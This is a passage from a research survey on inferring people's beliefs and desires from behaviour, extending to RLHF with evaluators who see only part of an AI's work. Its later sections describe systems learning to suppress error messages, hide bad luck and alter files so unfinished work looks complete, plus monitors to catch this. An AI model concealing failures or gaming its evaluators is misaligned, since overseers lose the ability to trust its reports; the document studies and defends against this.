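The factors after the prior describe what a person in that position would see, how their beliefs would change under the belief update given earlier, and how they would then choose under the Boltzmann rule. Summing the probabilities over every variable except R gives a distribution over the person's desires alone, and summing over every variable except b₀ gives one over their initial beliefs.

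In one example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find that truck behind the building. The Mexican truck is absent, so an observer who considered only the trucks present could not reach this conclusion.

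Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of such walks, with the student as a triangle on a grid. The participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. The analysis left out five of the 78 animations because no rational student would have taken those paths.

A second experiment reversed the problem by asking 176 online participants to infer where the food carts were from the actor's path. The participants knew that the actor liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one case, the actor looks north, walks far enough west to see what is there, then returns north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly judged that B was in the north and A in the west. The actor would not have left an open A, and he would have checked the east before returning for B unless he had already found A closed.

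The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones.

| | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

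A model in which the actor knows everything cannot explain judgements about false beliefs. More tellingly, it was also worse at predicting judgements about desires. Treating walking as effortless worsened predictions in a similar way, because a detour is evidence of a strong desire or a confident expectation only if it takes effort.

The first experiment supports the theory less firmly than these figures suggest. A simple formula based on the direction of movement matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although it needed ten fitted weights and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. For desires, the 73 animations were variations on seven types of walk, and the full model did not predict the differences within a type. The second experiment is stronger evidence because the movement formula did much worse in it, despite having 48 fitted weights.

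Both experiments measure how closely a model agrees with human judgement, not whether it is right about the actor. Baker and colleagues point out that people may expect others to be more rational than they are, and a model that matches human observers would then make the same mistake. The first experiment also showed participants the student's field of view at every step, information that observers often lack.

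### Reward functions for actors who cannot see everything

Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty when it searches for a whole reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the method from MDPs to POMDPs, assuming that the observer knows everything about the problem except the reward function.

One test problem shows why the actor's beliefs matter. An actor faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The actor can also listen, which loses one point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After listening once, the actor is 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door would still lose 6.5 points on average. If a second attempt agrees with the first, the actor is 97% sure, and opening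 the door gains about 6.7 points on average. An observer who ignored the actor's beliefs would see the actor repeatedly lose points by listening instead of opening a door, and might conclude that the actor enjoys listening.

Sometimes the observer knows the actor's entire policy, including what the actor would do after signals that never came. This is realistic for some machines. Choi and Kim mention dialogue systems whose designers wrote the rules by hand without ever stating what reward the rules were meant to maximise. They represent such a policy as a diagram in which each node stands for an action, and an arrow for each possible signal leads to the next node. A reward function is admissible if no alternative would have been better for the actor:

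value of the actor's policy at belief b ≥ value of the alternative at belief b

There are infinitely many alternative policies and beliefs, so the method checks only small departures from the actor's policy, at beliefs the actor would reach. The values of the actor's policy and the alternatives are linear in the rewards, so a standard optimisation program can solve the problem. To avoid the trivial answer of zero rewards everywhere, the program maximises the total margin by which the actor's policy beats the alternatives, with a penalty that favours few non-zero rewards.

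In four of the five test problems, the best policy for the learned reward earned as much true reward as the actor's own policy. In the fifth, a rover collects rocks without knowing which are valuable. The rover's own policy earned 21.1 points of true reward, and the policy computed from the learned reward earned 13.4 points less. Both policies earned the same learned reward, so even complete knowledge of what the rover would do was not enough to identify its goal.

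An observer of people has at best trajectories, which are records of what happened on particular occasions. Choi and Kim assume that these records contain the actor's actions and the signals the actor received, from which the observer can reconstruct the actor's belief at each step. Their algorithm then guesses weights for the features of the reward, computes the best policy for those weights, compares that policy's discounted feature counts with the actor's, and revises the weights. Each round requires solving a POMDP, which took 79% of the computing time on average.

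The two best versions of this method used 2,000 trajectories per problem and recovered the actor's full performance in the four easier problems. For the rover, they did better when given a rough idea of what the actor might care about. They scored 20.1 and 20.4 points when Choi and Kim supplied 11 features that matched the structure of the true reward, and 17.8 and 19.1 with a separate weight for each of 1,024 combinations of state and action. A third version, which compared estimated values instead of feature counts, scored −26.4.

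A learned reward can produce good performance on the original task without describing the actor's purpose. In another of the five problems, the actor must reach "heaven" and avoid "hell" but does not know which is which until it visits a priest. The true rewards lie only in heaven and hell, but the program, given the actor's policy, learned rewards for particular moves. These rewards fitted the actor's whole route, including the visit to the priest. A helper that relied on them might send someone to the priest even if that person already knew the way to heaven.

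### Actors with the wrong model of the world

Choi and Kim's actor can be uncertain, but it knows how its actions affect the world and how reliable its senses are. People can be wrong about both. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) call an actor rational but not optimal if it makes the best choices according to a flawed model of the world. They try to recover that model and the actor's rewards together.

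One method separates the true properties of the world, φ, from the properties the actor assumes, θ. The assumed properties include how the actor thinks it moves, how noisy it thinks its senses are and what it finds rewarding.

1. A neural network learns to act well for any θ within a range, by practising on a new random θ in each episode.
2. The observer takes a recording of the true states and the actor's actions, and starts with a guess for θ.
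3. For that guess, it samples signals the actor might have received and works out the beliefs they would have produced.
4. It changes θ in the direction that makes the sampled signals and the recorded actions more probable, and repeats from step 3.

Step 3 removes a strong assumption of Choi and Kim's approach, because the observer no longer has to know what the actor saw.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A "firefly" lights up briefly somewhere on a virtual plain, and the actor has to travel there and stop. There are no landmarks, so the actor can judge its position only from how the ground seems to flow past. An actor that overestimates its own speed will stop too early, and an observer who assumes that it knows its speed will think it wanted to stop short of the firefly. The method's parameter estimates closely matched the true values.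 However, the actor was simulated and came from the same family of models that the method searched. Recovering the beliefs of an animal or a person is much harder.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, address the more specific problem of distinguishing poor perception from a person's preferences among different actions and places. Their observer sees only the actor's movements, not the commands sent to its muscles or motors, and continually updates a probability distribution over what the actor believes.

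Their clearest example is a room with a light in it. The actor has to reach a target in the dark but is unsure of its own position, with an error that grows with its distance from the light:

perceived position = true position + σ × (distance from the light) × random noise

A sensible actor first walks towards the light to find out where it is, and then goes to the target. An actor that simply likes the light might take much the same path. Straub and colleagues represent that liking by a cost,

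c × (distance from the light)²

at every step, and ask whether an observer can tell σ from c. They simulated 100 journeys with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, so the actor had no liking for the light at all. Their method recovered values close to both. A standard method without a model of the actor's perception fitted the same journeys by inferring a desire to be in that part of the room. The two causes can be separated because poor perception also affects how the actor moves. Each journey drifts off course in its own way, more so in the dark, and a fondness for light would not produce that pattern.

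In a simulated arm-reaching task, the median error in the estimated parameters was 11%, compared with 93% for the standard method. In the hardest of the four tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the errors were 41% and 382% respectively. All the data came from simulations, and the observer knew the form of the equations behind them. The method also summarises the actor's belief as a single best guess with some spread around it. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when a belief doesn't have that shape, such as when somebody thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the car.

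### Language models inside the planner

All of these methods require somebody to write down how a sensible person would act in each situation, which is feasible for a grid or a virtual plain but not for ordinary life. A language model might supply that knowledge. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bayesian calculation but uses a language model to estimate π(a | b, g), the probability that someone with belief b and goal g would take action a.

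The program first turns a video and its accompanying text into a symbolic record of the scene and the person's actions. It then compares hypotheses such as "wants wine and thinks it is in the cabinet". For each hypothesis, it tracks where the person could still believe the object is, ruling out places as the person looks into them, and multiplies the probabilities of the person's actions. It selects the hypothesis with the highest product.

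Large language models know more about the world, but smaller ones are easier to train for a particular task. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and use the effect of that training to correct a large model that they leave untouched:

corrected probability ∝ large model × (small model after training ÷ small model before training)

If training doubles the probability that the small model assigns to opening the cabinet, the formula also doubles the large model's figure, before rescaling.

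The planner was tested on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home. Half of the questions are about what the person believes, and half are about what the person wants.

| Percentage correct, with video and text | Beliefs | Goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| Planner with Llama 3.1 405B | 87.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Best earlier method | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
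| GPT-4V | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.0 |

The earlier method also used a Bayesian calculation, with a smaller language model. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the questions directly. It got 94% of one kind of belief question right and 13% of another, while the planner scored between 76% and 93% on all three kinds. GPT-4V is now an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do without the Bayesian framework.

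The special training mattered more than size. Within the planner, Llama 3.1 405B scored 69% without the small model's correction, while the small trained model, one fiftieth as large, scored 76%. Combining the two gave the 81%, and replacing the large model with a newer 70-billion-parameter model worked just as well. The planner also scored about 80% when Zhang and colleagues moved the stories to settings absent from the training data, including ancient Egypt and outer space.

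The planner is simpler than the older methods in that it rules out a location once the person has looked there, so it cannot account for the oversights that explained the return to drawer 1 in the previous section. The benchmark also covers only where objects are, but people have false beliefs about many other things, such as other people's plans or whether a shop is open.

### Evidence that separates belief from desire

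Better calculation doesn't help if the behaviour itself is ambiguous. Suppose walking around the building takes effort worth 2 units to the student. He thinks there is a 20% chance of finding a truck there that he values 15 units more than the one in front of him, so he expects to gain 0.2 × 15 − 2 = 1 unit. Another student is 75% sure of finding a truck that she values only 4 units more, so she also expects to gain 0.75 × 4 − 2 = 1 unit. Under the Boltzmann rule, they set off around the building equally often. An observer who sees only how often each student sets off can't tell whether that student thinks there is a small chance of a much better truck or a large chance of a slightly better one.

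Removing the uncertainty can separate the two. If each student's preferred truck is in plain view but takes eight more units of effort to reach than the near one, the first student will usually go to it and the second usually won't. Choices between options a person fully understands therefore show what the person wants, which can help an observer interpret choices made in ignorance.

A person's reaction to finding the truth is also informative. The student's turn at the corner reveals more than his walk up to it, and in the experiment both people's and the model's inferences were stronger for complete walks than for interrupted ones. How much his reaction reveals also depends on what he finds. If the far spot is empty and he goes back to the Korean truck, he was probably hoping for another truck, but we can't tell whether it was the Lebanese or the Mexican one. People also sometimes turn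 back because they give in to something tempting on the way.

Searching is a sign of uncertainty, especially when looking and going are separate actions. Baker and colleagues imagine a window in the wall that the student can look through but not climb through. If the window is closer than the corner, their model predicts that he will sometimes go to the window first. That makes sense only if he wants to know what is behind it. Eye movements are similar clues and take much less effort. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) describes a laboratory task in which people watched two locations for brief events. Where they looked depended on their changing expectations about the events, not on what was on the screen.

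An observer can also give a person new information and watch what she does. Suppose someone tells the woman about café A after she has walked past it once. If she goes there the next time, the probability that she prefers A rises from 0.36 to 0.83. If she walks past again, the probability that she prefers B rises from 0.64 to 0.94. The observer learns more about her preference from one day when she is known to know about A than from any number of days before she was told.

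An observer may know what the person has had a chance to see. If the woman has eaten at café A before, ignorance can't explain why she passed it, and the probability of B goes to 0.90. If she has just moved to the city and hasn't heard of A, the probability returns to 0.50, because passing a place she doesn't know about is no evidence of her taste. Ying and colleagues point out that this also determines whom to learn from. A friend who isn't hungry is no guide to where to eat, even if she knows the good restaurants, and neither is a hungry friend who is new in town. It can help to wait until the newcomer has learned more, or to watch the knowledgeable friend when she is hungry and remember where she went.

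### Should a helper serve the plan or the aim?

A helper that suspects someone is acting on a false belief has to decide whether to help with the person's plan or with the goal behind it. For example, if a cook wants to salt the soup but reaches for a jar of sugar, thinking it is salt, a robot could follow her plan by handing her the jar or help her reach her goal by handing her the salt instead.

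A cook who reaches for a jar she wrongly believes holds salt intends both to use that jar and to salt the soup, since she is committed to both. But she chose the jar only because of what she believes is in it, and would give up on it as soon as she learned the truth. A helper that is certain of the mistake should therefore put her aim of salting the soup ahead of her choice of jar. A helper that only imitates people would copy their mistakes along with their skills. In the terms of inverse rational control, a helper that plans for her instead keeps the rewards it has inferred, replaces her model of the world with a correct one, and plans again.

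The helper's diagnosis may be wrong. Perhaps the soup is meant to be sweet, or the cook refilled the jar this morning. In the café example, a helper that assumed the woman had overlooked A and quietly steered her there would take her to the café she likes less 64% of the time. In the room with the light, a helper that mistook the actor's detour for a love of light would put the actor beside the lamp, when the actor needed a lamp at the target.

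Usually the best course is to tell the person. Saying "That's the sugar" takes a few seconds, leaves the decision with the cook and, as with the news about the café, gives the helper evidence about what she wants. Correcting one fact that she would obviously want to know also requires much less of the helper's own judgement than acting on the preferences she would have if she were rational and fully informed, which is another target for AI systems that Gabriel considers.

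A helper that questions every odd choice would soon become annoying. If a cook mistakes sugar for salt but has plenty of time and has not yet salted the soup, the robot may not need to interrupt until the spoon is in the jar. If the jar contains drain cleaner, the robot should hold on to it first and explain afterwards. Both responses assume that the helper knows better than the person and has no stake in the mistake, which may not be true when the false belief is about the helper's own work.

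## Feedback from people who see only part of an AI system's work

A person's false belief about an AI system's work does the most damage when that person also grades the work. Many developers train language models on such grades using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of the system's attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and developers train the system until its work scores well on the reward model. The system learns what the evaluators intend only from their verdicts, which depend on what they can see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

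### Comparisons with a full view

Suppose for now that the evaluator sees everything. The usual model applies the Boltzmann rule to complete executions. If G(τ) is the return of execution τ, then

P(evaluator prefers τ to τ′) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β [G(τ) − G(τ′)]))

With β = 1, an evaluator who prefers τ to τ′ 73% of the time must value τ one unit more, because 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the difference in return between any two executions, which determines every return up to a shared constant. Neither this constant nor an unknown β, which only rescales the returns, changes which policy is best. The rewards of single states may stay uncertain, for instance because of potential shaping, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

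### Learning how good the work looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, take away the full view and keep the other assumptions. Their evaluator sees only o(τ), which might be a log or a final report, and forms a belief B(τ′ | o(τ)) about what happened. The evaluator then compares expected returns under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these verdicts as if the evaluator had seen the executions themselves. If each execution always looks the same to the evaluator, unlimited comparisons teach the reward model the apparent return

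G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o(τ)) × G(τ′)

where the sum runs over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened. The system then learns to do work that looks good. Methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem because they use the same verdicts.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a driver and then a program that needs it, and the evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing the program earns 10, while a failed attempt at the program loses 5 points. The assistant can leave error messages on, so that a failure appears in the log, or suppress them, so that it doesn't. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses 6. Suppose the program installs half the time. An evaluator who finds nothing about the program in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped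 after the driver and that it hid a failure.

| | True return, on average | Apparent return, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator rates hiding errors highest, although installing openly is best. An open failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure has a return of −5, and stopping early has a return of 1, but both leave a silent log. The evaluator can't tell them apart, so it values a silent log at their average, −2.

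The evaluator would prefer open installation only if they were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. In simulations, agents learned to hide errors below this exact threshold and to install openly above it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each execution, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a given policy, J its average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

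- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and makes the work look better. The definition does not require the system to intend to mislead anyone.

Overjustification means giving up too much return to reassure the evaluator. Suppose the program installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, but the evaluator estimates that return at −4.4. An open attempt at the program returns −2.5 on average, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so training favours the attempt even though its only benefit is to show that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

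Lang and colleagues prove that training in this setting cannot go wrong without at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that each execution always looks the same to the evaluator. Take a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return, and compare it with one that is best by true return but not by apparent return. The policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

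E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, which makes both sides of the equation larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

An evaluator's trust can cause problems, just as suspicion can. In another example, a program installs without leaving any message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds tiresome. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a detailed log 4 and a failure −1. Half of all attempts succeed, so quiet installation is best, with an average value of 2. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values an empty log at 4.5, so the assistant learns to stop without installing anything. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log. Quiet installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because it produces either the same empty log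 as doing nothing or a visible failure.

A policy can also learn to hide bad luck. Lang and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which we can illustrate with a server whose owner sees only whether it is busy or idle each hour. Some days start with a disk fault, which is worth −10 and keeps the server busy for an hour. Other days start with a useful job, which is worth 2 and also takes an hour. After a fault, the server could still run the useful job, for a total of −8, but two busy hours in a row would reveal the fault, so the owner would value them at −8. If the server stays idle after the fault, the total is −10, but the owner sees only one busy hour. An owner who thinks a fault and a useful job are equally likely values that hour at −4. Training therefore teaches the server to skip useful work after a fault it did not cause. With the signs reversed, a policy can learn to do something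 that lowers the total just to reveal good luck.

All these failures depend on a mismatch between what evaluators believe and what the system does. If an evaluator knew the system's exact policy, understood the environment perfectly and reasoned by Bayes' rule, apparent and true returns would agree on average. Such an evaluator would know that the assistant always hides its errors and would treat a silent log as a failure, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding them. Real evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it.

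### What remains hidden when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it uses a false model of the evaluator. A better learner might know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, and interpret the feedback accordingly, but the feedback may still not be enough to determine what the evaluator wants.

Suppose outcomes A and B look the same to an evaluator, who thinks them equally likely. The evaluator's verdicts then reveal only the average of their values. If that average is 2, A could be worth 4 and B 0, or A could be worth −6 and B 10. Both pairs of values predict the same verdicts, however many comparisons the evaluator makes, but the agent should aim for A under the first pair and B under the second.

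Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Returns G̃ fit the same comparisons as the true returns G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under every belief the evaluator might form, as the difference (−10, +10) does here, and it must itself be a total of rewards for individual states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best.

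The condition about state rewards sometimes removes all the ambiguity. In the quiet installation example, the logs that the evaluator can interpret with certainty determine the value of each visible step, and therefore of stopping. If stopping is worth 0, and an evaluator who is 90% sure of success values a silent log at 4.5, then a quiet success must be worth 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5.

It also helps if the evaluator's beliefs vary. Suppose the evaluator also meets A and B in another situation, where they again look alike but the evaluator is 80% sure of A. Values of (4, 0) now give an average of 3.2 and values of (−6, 10) give −2.8, so the two pairs produce different verdicts. In an example by Lang and colleagues, the duration of a hidden event changes the evaluator's belief in this way, much as timing revealed how firmly a person gripped the clay balls.

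They tested the idea on the two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator and gave the learner the evaluator's exact choice probabilities. The table shows what the assistant learned to do with each method.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the evaluator's view modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that needs a driver, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
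| Program that needs a driver, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| Program that installs quietly, 50% | 90% success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| Program that installs quietly, 50% | 10% success | Install with a detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases. Modelling the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy in three and failed in the other because the feedback was ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two outcomes. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the true values of 10 for each fit the feedback no better than 0 without suppression and 20 with it, and the second pair rewards hiding errors. Modelling the evaluator's view succeeded when the program installs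 only 10% of the time, but the same ambiguity exists in that case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can even lead to worse choices. Suppose A and B are worth 1 each and look the same to the evaluator, while C is worth 2 and the evaluator can tell it apart from them. Standard RLHF values A and B at 1 each and correctly chooses C. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs might instead value A at 11 and B at −9, and so choose A. These values fit the feedback equally well if the evaluator thinks A and B are equally likely, because they also average 1.

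A more cautious learner would consider all the values that fit the feedback. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing whatever minimizes the worst-case loss. Suppose the values of A and B can only be (4, 0) or (−6, 10). Choosing A loses 16 if the second pair is right, and choosing B loses 4 if the first pair is right. Choosing A one time in five limits the average loss to 3.2 in either case. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

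### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that evaluators think in features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw, since people don't really hold a probability distribution over everything a system might have done. The return of an execution is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator scores what they see with the same sum, but uses the features they believe are there. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that evaluators give numerical scores instead of comparisons.

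A belief model is complete if the scores leave no ambiguity about the return. One sufficient condition is that the features of every possible execution are a weighted sum of feature combinations the evaluator has at some point believed they were seeing.

Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 2 and a security flaw at −10, but gives a valid program a score of 2 because they missed its flaw. A standard learner would infer that the flaw did no harm. A learner with the right model of the evaluator's beliefs would account for the missed flaw and avoid this mistake. However, if the evaluator never notices a flaw in any program, the scores don't depend on how much they value flaws, so a return function that rewards flaws would fit the scores just as well.

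Adding a valid program whose flaw the evaluator does notice solves the problem. The evaluator scores it −8, which is 10 lower than the score for valid code alone, and the learner can apply that difference to the flaw the evaluator missed. Evaluators can therefore miss some mistakes, as long as they recognise each kind at least sometimes and the learner knows when they did.

### Nobody knows what the evaluator believes

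The main objection is that no learner has this knowledge. People's beliefs differ, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that specifying them for a complex environment is unrealistic.

Their first reply is a robustness theorem. If the true beliefs leave no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the learner's model of them causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If ρ bounds the error in the belief model, then

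size of the error in the returns ≤ ρ × size of the true returns × Q

where Q depends on the evaluator's true beliefs and grows as they come closer to leaving an ambiguity. The quiet installation shows why that matters. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success and the learner assumes 85%, it infers a value of 4.5 ÷ 0.85 = 5.3 instead of 5. If the evaluator is only 10% sure and the learner assumes 5%, an error of the same size doubles the inferred value to 10.

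Another reply, from Lang and Forré, is that the learner may not need the evaluator's exact belief model. A broader model will do if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model can. They say that such a model covers the true one, and prove that it leads to the correct returns if it is also complete. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have translated some of those representations into concepts people understand. Whether the result would cover an evaluator's beliefs is an open question.

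*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) directly studies what evaluators believe about a system's abilities. Someone comparing the first halves of two drives might prefer a narrow mountain road if they think the car can handle it and the motorway if they don't. Simulations showed that evaluators often do better when they don't assume the system will act optimally. In a human study, beliefs about ability significantly affected people's preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. This makes it more plausible that developers could improve the accuracy of evaluators' beliefs, though beliefs about ability are easier to ask about than beliefs about what happened in a particular log.

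A different objection is that real people don't compute expected returns or follow the Boltzmann rule. Lang and colleagues answer that these assumptions are optimistic, so they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also give an example in which no way of judging would help. Suppose a proper repair usually works but sometimes fails visibly, while a cosmetic patch always looks exactly like a successful repair. If evaluators prefer apparent success to visible failure, the patch is the safer way to get approval. If they prefer visible failure, the system gets the most approval by failing on purpose. Training therefore never favours the proper repair, even when it is the best choice.

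### Experiments with language models

Experiments suggest the problem is real. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which people with limited time or expertise judged language models' answers and programs. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved more of their wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is an overestimation error when the answer is simply right or wrong and the evaluator is sure of the verdict. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, a model altered a file out of a simulated evaluator's sight so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete.

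Another AI system could read what evaluators don't have time to read. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models need someone to specify possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't suit open-ended conversation and tool use. Instead, they train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the complete record of the agent's actions and either describes a deception or reports that there is none, and a separate verifier checks this report against the record. The monitor gains points for exposing real deception and loses them for false accusations and missed cases. The agent receives a penalty for each deception the verifier confirms.

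The penalty for deception has to exceed the gain from it. In the example of the driver and the program, hiding errors raises the average apparent return by 1, and half of the attempts end in a hidden failure. If a monitor caught every hidden failure, any penalty above 2 per failure would outweigh that gain. Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent's best strategy is not to deceive. This also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough that honest, accurate monitoring still earns the highest reward.

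They tested the method on role-playing, question answering with a search tool and online shopping, using language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with the strongest alternative, it reduced deception by 26% more in role-playing. It raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in question answering and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent, which matters if people are to oversee systems more capable than themselves. But these models are small, and although the monitor helps when evaluators have no time to read a log, it can't make up for a crucial event missing from that log.

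Lang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could check some of the work in full, which takes more effort, and the rest from partial views. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the system about what they didn't see, although this works only if they can get truthful answers.

Even people who see all of an AI system's work may not foresee its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which people misjudge the later consequences of an interaction. Someone who has seen everything a shopping assistant did may approve of its choice but regret the purchase a week later. *RLHS* therefore proposes simulating the consequences of an interaction and then asking people for feedback in hindsight.

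## Chance outcomes and what they say about intentions

Luck also affects judgments made in hindsight. A shopper who regrets buying a kettle after a week may have had excellent advice but received the one faulty kettle in a hundred. An observer who infers intentions from results has the same difficulty, because results depend both on what the person was trying to do and on much that the person could not control.

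Let g be a person's goal, a the action and y the outcome. Suppose the goal affects the outcome only through the action, so that two people who do the same thing in the same situation face the same odds, whatever they want. Then

P(g | a, y) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(y | a)

The last factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities, just as the transition probabilities did in the corridor. Once the observer has seen the action, the outcome adds nothing about the goal. An observer who sees only the outcome has to sum over the actions that could have led to it:

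P(g | y) ∝ P(g) × Σₐ P(a | g) × P(y | a)

Imagine a game in which somebody wants a ball to land on the left or on the right, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. People aim at the side they want with probability 0.9, and the ball lands where they aimed it with probability 0.8. If the ball lands on the right and nobody saw the aim, the observer compares

- wants right: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
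- wants left: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

and concludes with probability 0.74 that the person wanted the right. If the observer saw the person aim to the left, the probability of wanting the left is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 wherever the ball lands.

An observer who sees only where the balls land can still learn something about what a person wants. Two landings on the right raise the probability that the person wants the right to 0.89, almost as much as seeing one aim would. But this depends on knowing the odds. If the floor slopes so steeply that most balls end up on the right wherever people aim them, an observer who doesn't know about the slope will grow steadily more confident that a person who wants the left wants the right.

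By this rule, the patient's death was not evidence against the surgeon who chose to operate. An AI system judged only by visible results can also learn to hide bad luck, as happened with the server that stayed idle after a disk fault.

### When the outcome does matter

The rule requires the observer to see the whole action. Suppose the observer can see which way people aim but not how carefully they throw. People who aim at the side they want throw carefully, and the ball lands there 95% of the time. People who aim at the other side by mistake throw carelessly, and the ball lands where they aimed only half the time. If someone aims left, the probability that they wanted the left rises from 0.9 to 0.94 when the ball lands on the left and falls to 0.47 when it lands on the right. The outcome is informative because it depends on how carefully the person threw, which the observer couldn't see.

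An outcome can also reveal odds that the actor knew and the observer did not. Suppose a golfer hits the ball well to the left of the flag, and it drifts back and lands beside the flag. The observer learns that there is a crosswind and, if the golfer knew about it, that the golfer was trying to reach the flag.

Finally, people take new actions in response to what happens. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes an agent crossing a grid of coloured tiles while a downward wind sometimes pushes it off course. The agent never reaches a yellow tile, but someone who sees which way it tried to move at each step can work out that it wanted to reach yellow and avoid red. An observer who treated the path as a successful example of the task would learn the wrong task.

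### Comparing an actor with the alternatives

If an accident is not itself evidence of intention, an observer can ask how much the actor's conduct contributed to its probability. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do this for AI agents whose policy the observer knows. Let P_π be the probability of an event under the agent's policy, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set would give it. The intention quotient is

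(P_π − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

The ratio is 1 if the agent did everything it could to bring the event about and 0 if it did everything it could to prevent the event. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much difference the agent could make.

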